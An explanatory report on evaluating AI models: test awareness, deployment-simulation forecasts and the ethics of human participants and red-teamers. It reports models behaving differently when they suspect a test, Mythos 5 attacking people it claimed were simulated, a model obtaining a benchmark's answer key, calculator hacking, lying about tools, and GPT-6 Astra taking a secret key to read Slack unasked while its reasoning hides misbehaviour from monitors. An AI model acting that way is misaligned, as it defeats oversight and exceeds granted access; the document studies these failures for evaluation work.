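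Suppose the health chatbot suspects a test in 90% of staged runs but only 10% of similar real situations. If it cancels bookings 2% of the time when suspicious and 12% of the time otherwise, the test will show a rate of 3% when the real rate is 11%. If it is instead less careful when suspicious, because it thinks the patients are imaginary, and cancels 12% of the time when suspicious and 2% otherwise, the test will show 11% when the real rate is 3%. If suspicion doesn't change the chatbot's behaviour, it doesn't bias the result, however often the chatbot suspects a test.

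peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect of the first kind. In one coding scenario, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. Telling a model about a test may also affect it differently from letting it work that out, and Fable 5.2 may already have been suspicious in some of the runs without the line. Still, the result suggests that a developer can't assume a new model will respond to tests as its predecessor did.

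In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) recreated a cybersecurity test in simulation. They found that Claude Mythos 5 often attacked people after reasoning, on invalid grounds, that those people were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Its suspicion may therefore have been more a justification for the attacks than the reason for them.

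Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a staged scenario as important evidence of a fault, even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. This is sensible because a model can also mistake real people for simulated ones, as happened when some tests reached live systems. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

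Awareness of being tested can also distort tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised a web-search benchmark and obtained the answers. Its score in those cases reflected its skill at finding the answer key rather than its skill at finding information on the web.

### Making tests harder to recognise

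The simplest remedy is to ignore any run in which the model mentions a test. Lynch and colleagues chose their main case studies from transcripts without such remarks, but acknowledge that this can't rule out unstated awareness. This filter can also discard most of the data. If a model raised the possibility in 96% of runs, a test of 20 runs would leave fewer than one usable run on average, and the remaining runs might be unusual in other ways.

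Lynch and colleagues also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro concealed its interference in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. There were too few runs to show whether suspicion made a difference.

Another remedy is to make the scenarios more convincing. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a checker that reviews each of the auditor's messages before it reaches the tested model and sends back any that seem implausible for rewriting. Staff also rewrote the seeds, adding background details and moving temptations later in the conversation. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced stated awareness by a median of 47.3%. For example, a model that had mentioned a test in 40% of runs would do so in about 21% after a reduction of that size. Anthropic expects unstated awareness to have fallen as well but has no firm evidence of how much.

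Some clues are easy to remove, such as a user who doesn't talk like a real person or a tool that contradicts itself. Others can't be removed because the test depends on them. The booking scenario needs a rule, a reason to break it and the means to do so, and a model may become suspicious because all three appear at once. Hiding the temptation among routine messages can also make the results misleading. Anthropic found that some models then took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, apparently because they had overlooked the opportunity. A low score in a subtle scenario may therefore mean only that the model didn't notice the temptation.

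Models may also recognise published scenarios from their training data. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by experimenting on models whose main training had finished before the blackmail scenario became public. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes that developers filter details of particular tests out of the training data. Cam's case so far rests mostly on intuition and conceptual argument. Filtering also wouldn't stop a model from noticing that a situation was too neat to be real.

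### Are contrived scenarios worth running?

Critics object that an invented dilemma shows only how a model responds to invented dilemmas. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, develop this objection for tests that describe a situation in a paragraph and ask what the model would do. In one of their examples, the model reads that the company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then has to say whether it will. An agent at work would instead find an email about an upgrade among others about lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and would have to work out for itself what the email meant and what it could do about it.

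They argue that an answer to the short prompt lacks construct validity as a measure of what the agent would do, because the inputs and available actions are different and the model may be unable to predict its own behaviour accurately. They acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and that the question remains open.

Scenarios with tools partly answer this objection, because the model acts instead of saying how it would act. But in many of them, the secret, the deadline and the opportunity still come together more conveniently than they would in real life. A good measure of character also shouldn't depend on a name, so the effect of changing Claude's name is another reason for doubt.

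Testers still have to construct rare situations to see them at all. With eight unauthorised cancellations per million conversations, the company would need to examine about 375,000 ordinary conversations to have a 95% chance of finding one. Twenty runs of the booking scenario would probably reveal the fault in an afternoon. This justifies running such tests, but it doesn't make the failure rates they measure more accurate or a clean result more reassuring. It also doesn't help with situations nobody has thought to construct.

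The lack of a reliable rate matters more for some decisions than for others. If the chatbot cancels bookings in an invented clinic, the company can require staff to confirm every cancellation, which is worth doing whether the problem would arise eight or 800 times in a million conversations. If the only remedy were to delay the release for six months, the company would need an estimate of how often the problem occurs in real use to weigh the harm against what patients would lose by waiting.

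## Can replaying past conversations forecast a new model's misbehaviour?

A staged scenario can show that the health chatbot is capable of cancelling appointments without permission, but not how often it will do this to patients. For faults that turn up in ordinary use, the company can estimate how often they will occur by replaying patients' conversations with its current chatbot and having the new one write the replies. Williams and colleagues tested this method, called deployment simulation, on OpenAI's GPT-5 series and compared its forecasts with the models' behaviour after release.

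### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. Developers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and keep each conversation up to that message. They call this opening a prefix.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet.
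4. Developers add any new kinds to their list and freeze the instructions for the graders, language models that label each reply. The share of replies flagged for a kind of misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label a sample of real replies, and developers compare the two rates.

For a category of misbehaviour *c*, let *r*<sub>c</sub>(X → Y) be the share of replies flagged when candidate model X answers prefixes from the older model Y. This is the predicted rate. Let *r*<sub>c</sub>(X) be the realised rate, which is the share flagged after X's release. The multiplicative error is whichever of these two ratios is larger:

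*r*<sub>c</sub>(X → Y) / *r*<sub>c</sub>(X) or *r*<sub>c</sub>(X) / *r*<sub>c</sub>(X → Y)

Suppose the health company replays 200,000 conversations and the grader flags 20 replies for a wrong dose, so the forecast is 10 per 100,000. If the real rate is 15, the error is 1.5. The error would be the same if the two rates were swapped. A perfect forecast has an error of 1. When a category has no flagged replies, one of the ratios would be infinite, so the researchers add half an event to each count and one to the sample size. Zero flags in 200,000 replies then count as 0.25 per 100,000.

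Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, so the forecasts may not hold for those. Of the 20 categories they tracked, eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as help with violent crime or encouragement of emotional dependence, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool.

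The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the first two made retrospectively. The median error was 1.5, and predicted and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who ignored the new model and repeated the old rates would also get a high correlation, because some behaviours are much more common than others in every model.

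Predicting changes is harder. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

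Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremist content, where every model had a perfect score and the test therefore predicted no change. Counting these as misses is fair, because a test that every model passes is a poor guide to changes. But on the other ten changes, the simulation got nine right and Challenging Prompts got seven, which is much less decisive. Across all categories, including those that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation got the direction of 84% of large changes right.

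For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared the simulation with the assumption that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. They scored each forecast *p* by how surprising it made the real result, *K* flagged replies out of *N*:

loss = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

The simulation had a lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (P = 0.66). It therefore showed no overall gain over assuming that nothing would change. Because common behaviours have the most influence on this score, a few categories largely decided the result. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

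| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's success in forecasting lying about tools almost exactly cancelled out its failure in forecasting fabricated facts. It predicted a slight fall in emotional reliance, but the real rate rose two and a half times, so the forecast would have left a company with lonely users less worried than it should have been.

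The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, so it has to decide whether to believe a forecast of a large change. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of them had the right direction, but those for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking had the wrong one.

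The GPT-5.4 forecasts in the table also weren't strictly made before release. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, but these didn't significantly beat either alternative. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The new forecasts were significantly better than those based on Challenging Prompts. After seeing the results, the team found a mistake in its calculations for Challenging Prompts. Correcting it made the advantage smaller (P = 0.047), and the researchers don't treat this result as confirmation. They also fixed a copying error that had made their own method look better than it was.

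### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classifies it as reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its training rewards it. Evaluators would probably not have thought to write a test for this in advance.

When Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's release using conversations with GPT-5, their audit detected calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1. This is the best evidence that replaying conversations can uncover unforeseen failures. But it is a single case, and calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the releases. The audit could still miss a rarer or subtler one.

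For GPT-5.4, the same method predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, falling to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reported no calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. This result deserves more trust than the GPT-5.4 forecast because OpenAI had since improved the simulation. But the method had nearly missed this behaviour once before, so only real conversations could show whether GPT-5.6 Sol engages in it.

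### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model differently. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own conversations after its release. The ratio of the predicted rate to the realised one then splits into two factors:

*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

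The terms in the first pair of square brackets differ only in their conversations. The terms in the second pair use conversations from the same release and differ only in their environment. The two errors can cancel. If the simulated environment halves a rate and the old conversations double it, the forecast will be exactly right by accident.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated the simulated replies differently from the live product. They have since fixed that software. This is encouraging, because a company can improve its software but can't control what its users say.

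A company can also measure the environment's error before release by replaying the current model's conversations and comparing the new replies with the real ones. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, the median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. It then compared simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and forecast that Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer bad replies about mental health.

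OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It did not correct for testing many categories, so some of the changes it reported may be flukes. As with simulated users, the simulation's error cancels out of the comparison only if it is the same for both models, and it may differ if one of them uses the browser more.

OpenAI has not been able to check all its later forecasts. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) described the method as "still experimental" and forecast that model's misbehaviour rates. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping the old version of its simulation and graders until it has checked the forecasts they produced.

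Changes in what users say caused smaller errors in this study but could matter more elsewhere. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week during one model's release than between successive models, although the largest changes were between models. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available. The health company would have a further reason to do so in winter, when patients' questions shift from sunburn to coughs.

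Mistakes by the graders are harder to notice because they affect both rates. Suppose the health company's grader wrongly flags 10 good replies in every 100,000, and the rate of truly dangerous replies rises from 2 to 6 in every 100,000. The company will measure a rise from about 12 to 16. If it had forecast 16, its prediction would seem perfect, and it would not realise that the rate of dangerous replies had tripled. OpenAI acknowledges that its grader for fabricated facts is less precise than it would like, and suspects that removing identifying details from conversations causes some false flags.

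### Imitating the tools

A model asked to fix a program may read files, run commands and contact other computers hundreds of times before replying. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. But in a plain replay, the files and services may have changed since the original conversation.

Williams and colleagues solved this by having another language model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. The simulator could see what the tools had returned in the original task and run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time. It could also search a database of past tool responses and had read-only access to network services.

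To check realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. The judge wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other. In later tests, a judge using GPT-5.6 Sol picked the simulated ending about 42% of the time, so the simulations were still realistic but not perfect.

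A simulated tool can give a convincing but wrong response. For example, an imitation booking system might offer a three o'clock appointment when the real one has none. The original tool results are also less useful when the new model approaches a task differently from the old one, which is when developers most need the simulation to be right. At Nubank, which uses invented customers instead of replayed conversations, Alcobaça and colleagues report that most of the engineering effort went into making the simulation work with the bank's software. Their screen caught faults in how agents called tools.

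OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from 54,218 internal coding tasks. Severe misbehaviour here means an action that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. A monitor flagged 34 such cases for GPT-6 Astra (0.063%) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%), a difference too large to be explained by chance. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

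The comparison could still be biased because the monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating, so some of the apparent improvement may come from misbehaviour being harder to detect.

In an earlier forecast, the simulation suggested that severe misbehaviour would be more common in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. However, some of the prefixes came from employees who were already using a nearly finished version of Sol, so the forecast didn't rely only on an older model's conversations.

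### Can models tell a replay from real use?

Models often recognise staged scenarios as tests. Williams and colleagues checked whether they also recognise replays by having GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and about 5.1% of replayed ones. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" made many of the tests recognisable. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

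This measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for unprompted remarks about being in an alignment test. Such remarks appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of the transcripts from two groups of alignment tests. The rate in replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations, so suspicion should bias the forecasts very little.

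Simulated tools may reduce this advantage. In the coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of simulated runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original tasks. The original tasks involved a mixture of models, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

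In a forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, one commenter links such remarks to tool errors and other surprises, like a file that has changed since the model last looked at it. The commenter notes that this happens in both real and simulated use. If so, making a simulation smoother than real use would make it less realistic.

### Public conversations

Outside researchers can't usually get a company's private conversations, and a company launching its first chatbot doesn't have any. Both can use WildChat instead, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their chats.

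Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

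*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The old conversations provoked calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 about as often as real use did, even though they long predated the model. But 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so a forecast could still be far off. The errors were much larger for behaviours involving tools and long tasks. About two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

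Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 of the conversations with 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to check for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. This is surprising because Petri tests for dramatic failures in invented situations, while WildChat consists of everyday chats. Perhaps models that behave well in ordinary conversations also behave well under pressure. Or, as Sheahan and Carroll suggest, ordinary faults such as made-up facts may have a large influence on Petri's average scores, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about dangerous behaviour.

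An OpenAI model may also judge other OpenAI models too leniently. Switching judges barely changed the ranking, but the second judge was also an OpenAI model. The same concern applies to the evidence for deployment simulation described here, since OpenAI chose the categories, wrote the graders and counted the results. Another developer could test the method more independently by running it on its own conversations. Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to check how well public data predicts their own models' behaviour.

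### Failures too rare to appear

Even a perfect simulation can miss a rare failure. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, and the company would need a sample of about 30 million for a 95% chance of seeing it. A million replies without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 per million, so the company could find no failures in its simulation and still have 30 in its first 10 million conversations.

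OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no examples. Even with ten flagged replies, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 5 to 18, so the true rate could be half the estimate or nearly twice it.

One remedy is to replay more of the conversations in which the failure is likely and then correct for having done so. Suppose 1% of patients' conversations mention blood thinners, and the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in one of every 2,000 of these but never in other conversations. The overall rate is 5 per million. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain 0.5 such failures on average. If the company instead replays 100,000 conversations about blood thinners, it should find about 50, and the overall rate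 is

0.01 × 50/100,000 = 5 per million

The company would still have to sample the other conversations, in case the failure also occurs there.

Other methods save effort by changing how the replies are generated. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) introduces a way to estimate how often a model will give a harmful reply to a particular query. Researchers create an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful replies more often, and weight each of its replies by

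probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as one-thousandth of a failure. On tests of misuse and misalignment, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It could estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. At that rate, 500 ordinary replies would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

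*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no second model. It pauses the original model at intervals as it writes, uses the model's internal calculations to judge which unfinished replies are most likely to end in the failure, and puts more of the remaining effort into those. In the paper's tests on safety-related tasks, the method was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling.

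These methods make rare failures easier to measure, but researchers still need to know which failure they are looking for and to have queries that could cause it. If the health company's old chatbot couldn't book appointments, its records will contain few conversations that could lead the new one to cancel a booking, so the company will have to invent them.

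## What is owed to the people who take part?

Replaying old conversations can't show how a new chatbot affects its users, so the health company also needs patients to try it. The company has duties to these patients because they take a risk mainly for the sake of later users.

### Principles and working rules

*The Belmont Report*, which a US national commission wrote in 1979, sets out three principles for research on people. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, and protecting those who can't fully make that decision. Beneficence means minimizing possible harms and maximizing possible benefits. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. The commission's examples of injustice include the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which researchers tracked the disease in poor, rural Black men and withheld effective treatment long after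 it became available.

These principles can conflict. A lonely patient may want to join a trial that could make her more dependent on the chatbot. Respect for persons favours letting her choose, while beneficence may favour keeping her out.

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki sets out similar principles for medical research. Its 2024 revision replaces the word "subjects" with "participants" and calls on everyone involved in medical research to follow it, not just doctors. That would include engineers testing a health chatbot. But the declaration isn't a law, and it doesn't cover non-medical products such as coding agents.

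US researchers get most of their working rules from the Common Rule, a federal regulation published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) as *Protection of Human Subjects*. It requires informed consent, so researchers must explain the study's purpose, length, procedures and foreseeable risks. They must begin with the main reasons why someone might or might not want to join. The company should therefore warn patients at the top of its form that the chatbot could tell a seriously ill person to stay at home, rather than mention "possible inaccuracies" later in the form.

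Participants can leave at any time without penalty or loss of benefits they would otherwise have. A patient who leaves the trial must keep her usual access to the clinic. Paying the whole fee at the end would make leaving costly, so the company should pay by the week.

An ethics review board has to approve most studies in advance. The board needs at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person with no ties to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest can't take part in the review. The board checks that the risks are as small as sound research allows and reasonable in relation to the benefits. It can also suspend a study after unexpected serious harm.

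How closely the board examines a study depends partly on whether the risk is more than minimal. The Common Rule defines minimal risk as harm or discomfort no more likely or severe than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. This definition is hard to apply to chatbots, because a product can be common and still be harmful. A board could classify four weeks of conversation as minimal risk because many people talk to a chatbot every day, so it should ask what the version under test might do.

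### Which tests does the law cover?

The Common Rule applies to research that US federal agencies conduct, fund or otherwise regulate. It defines research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalizable knowledge, which may exclude some routine product testing. Much of the testing that AI companies pay for themselves therefore falls outside it.

| Test | Does the Common Rule apply? |
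|---|---|
| A university uses a federal grant to test a chatbot on patients | Yes |
| A company pays to test its own chatbot on patients | Usually not, though medical-product rules or state laws may apply |
| Federally funded researchers replay old conversations that they can't readily link to anyone | Usually not, because they have no identifiable information |
| Federally funded red-teamers attack a chatbot, and researchers study only its replies | Usually not, because the research isn't about the red-teamers |

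The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for studies of the medical products it regulates, and these could apply to the health chatbot if it counts as a medical device. NIH, the US government's medical research agency, tells researchers that an AI study needs board review if it meets either the Common Rule's definitions or the FDA's. Some studies must follow both sets of rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the FDA proposed bringing the two sets closer in 2022 but never finalised the change.

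Removing names doesn't always make a replayed conversation anonymous. A patient who mentions a rare disease and a small town may be easy to find. The Congressional Research Service notes concerns that AI is making it easier to identify people from supposedly anonymous data. The Common Rule requires regulators to re-examine their definition of identifiable information at least every four years. An HHS advisory committee has pointed out that AI research relies on exemptions written before such research was common.

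Companies not covered by the rule can adopt safeguards voluntarily. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes what two companies report doing for red-teamers. In its account of external red-teaming, OpenAI stresses informed consent, fair pay and mental health resources, while Anthropic measured its red-teamers' wellbeing. These steps are useful, but they don't give anyone outside the company the power to block a study.

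The health company could hire an independent board, since the Common Rule already lets institutions rely on boards they don't run. A company that does this voluntarily could still overrule the board or look for a more lenient one, whereas under the Common Rule an institution's officials can't approve a study the board has rejected. The company could come close to that protection by publishing the board's decisions and publicly promising to follow them.

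### Can people consent to a study whose purpose is hidden?

Some tests stop working if participants know everything about them. If nurses knew which answers contained planted errors, they would catch them all. The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold information only if the study truly needs it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and they plan a suitable debriefing. Researchers must never hide a risk to get people to join, and they must answer direct questions truthfully. If a nurse asks whether some of the errors are deliberate, the company has to tell her, even if that spoils her results.

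The Common Rule exempts some brief, harmless studies in which adults agree beforehand that researchers may mislead them. A one-hour study in which people check invented answers could qualify. An eight-week study of a chatbot that might make people dependent could not, because it isn't brief and its effects may last. The 2016 experiment in which a fire alarm sounded and a robot guided people through artificial smoke would also be hard to exempt, because the alarm could have frightened them.

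For other studies, a board can waive or alter the consent requirements if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable otherwise, and the change doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. It isn't enough that full consent would be inconvenient.

Asking people to agree to deception in advance preserves some of their choice but can make them suspicious, like the programmer who expected a trap. The company can limit this suspicion by telling its nurses months ahead that a few answers will be tests, without saying when. American voters in a study of covert persuasion received a similarly general warning.

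### Does debriefing undo a false belief?

People can continue to believe something false after a debriefing has told them the truth. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard told people that they had done well or badly at distinguishing real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers then revealed that they had fixed the scores in advance. People who had received high scores still rated their own ability more highly than those who had received low ones. A fuller debriefing, which also explained how false impressions persist, largely removed the effect.

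The company should test whether its debriefing corrects false beliefs created by the study. Suppose a chatbot's false claim raises patients' belief in a useless cold remedy by 20 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the control group. If the gap is still 6 points after the debriefing, the company has corrected only 70% of the effect and needs to explain more.

People who leave a study early also need to be debriefed. If a study with a hidden purpose lost as many people as the MIT and OpenAI trial of ChatGPT did, over 1,500 could be left misinformed. Researchers need a way to contact them, even though keeping contact details makes the study less anonymous.

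To measure how long a false belief lasts, researchers would have to leave it uncorrected for that long. A few days may be acceptable for a belief about cold remedies, but not for one about drug doses.

Opinions create a different problem, because there may be no correct answer to give participants afterwards. After a persuasion study about universal basic income, for example, researchers can explain what the chatbot was designed to do and offer the arguments it left out, but they shouldn't tell participants what to think about the policy.

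### May people in crisis or children take part?

The Belmont Report asks researchers to justify involving vulnerable people at all, and to recruit adults before children. It also objects to placing more burdens on people who are badly off when others could take the risk, unless the research concerns their own condition. The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki adds that researchers should weigh the harm of leaving vulnerable people out. If the company never tests its chatbot with depressed patients, they will first use it after release, perhaps with no clinician watching.

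The company can start with simulated patients and role-playing clinicians, move on to healthy adults, and only then recruit people with mild symptoms, under supervision. Someone in an acute crisis may be unable to weigh a consent form and needs help more than an invitation to a trial. Researchers could ask people while they are well whether they would take part during a future episode, as long as they can still refuse when the episode happens.

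For children, US rules on federally supported research generally require a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's own agreement. The exemption for harmless studies in which participants agree to be deceived covers only adults.

A teenager whose parents let her join a chatbot study may tell the chatbot things that she hides from them. If they can read the conversations, she will probably hold back, and the study won't show how teenagers really use the chatbot. When parents can't read the conversations, a clinician has to watch for danger instead. The company should tell the teenager and her parents beforehand what would make the clinician break confidentiality. It shouldn't recruit teenagers at all if the trials with adults have found serious harm.

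### What if the answer becomes clear halfway through?

Under the Common Rule, researchers must, where appropriate, monitor the data for safety and tell participants about new findings that might change their minds about staying in the study. The Declaration of Helsinki goes further and requires researchers to consider changing or stopping a study once the risks outweigh the benefits or the results are conclusive.

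Suppose the company compares its chatbot with an advice line, and halfway through the trial doctors have found seven missed emergencies, six of them in the chatbot arm. If the arms are the same size and the chatbot makes no difference, each case is equally likely to occur in either arm. The chance that at least six of the seven would be in the chatbot arm is

(7 + 1) / 2<sup>7</sup> = 6.25%

This result misses the usual 5% threshold, but waiting for a significant one could mean more missed emergencies. The company should pause the trial and have a doctor read the six conversations. An hour's reading may show whether the chatbot gave bad advice, which the statistics can't show.

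If six of the seven cases were in the control arm instead, fairness to those patients would be a reason to stop and give everyone the chatbot. But trials that stop early because of good results tend to exaggerate the benefit, since they are more likely to stop during a lucky run. A shorter trial is also less likely to reveal harms that are rare or slow to appear. It is therefore reasonable to require stronger evidence to stop for benefit than for harm, and to offer the control patients the chatbot when the trial ends.

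Someone outside the product team should compare results between the arms. Staff who know that one arm is doing worse may start treating its patients differently, and people whose bonuses depend on the release date are poor judges of whether to stop the trial.

### People paid to provoke harmful output

Red-teamers may fall outside the rules on research participants, but their work can still hurt them. They might spend a day trying to get a model to produce racist abuse or encourage suicide, recording each success and starting again. Pendse and colleagues argue that this differs from reading such material, because red-teamers have to play the person who wants it. They cite research in which red-teamers reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job.

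People may find a simulation distressing even when they know that nobody real is involved. Pendse and colleagues describe a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text.

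*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little research on how common such distress is among red-teamers, so the best figures come from content moderators, who review disturbing posts for online platforms. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators at international contractors and also studied 45 people in the United States, who were moderators, data labellers or technical-support workers. In both samples, about 26% of moderators had probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and between 42% and 49% had probable depression.

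In clinical interviews, the American moderators were about eight times as likely as the comparison workers to have a current mood disorder. That ratio is very uncertain because it is based on only 45 people. Moderators who were struggling may have been more willing to answer a survey about mental health. Many moderators also see far more graphic images than someone testing a text chatbot. The figures are a reason to monitor red-teamers, but they can't be used to estimate how many red-teamers are ill.

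Red-teaming can also be rewarding. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people from South Korea's regional universities, who often face prejudice about their education, to get language models to produce that prejudice. Participants experienced stress and negative thoughts about their group, but also felt they were protecting others. Pendse and colleagues report that Anthropic's red-teamers also felt positive about their tasks.

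Kim and colleagues warned of offensive content in their recruitment notice and screened applicants for symptoms of trauma. They excluded seven people after this screening and gave them information about counselling. They also measured participants' mood and self-esteem before and after the session, which lasted two to two and a half hours and paid $38. The screening protected the people most at risk, but the study may therefore understate the effect on an unscreened workforce doing the job every day.

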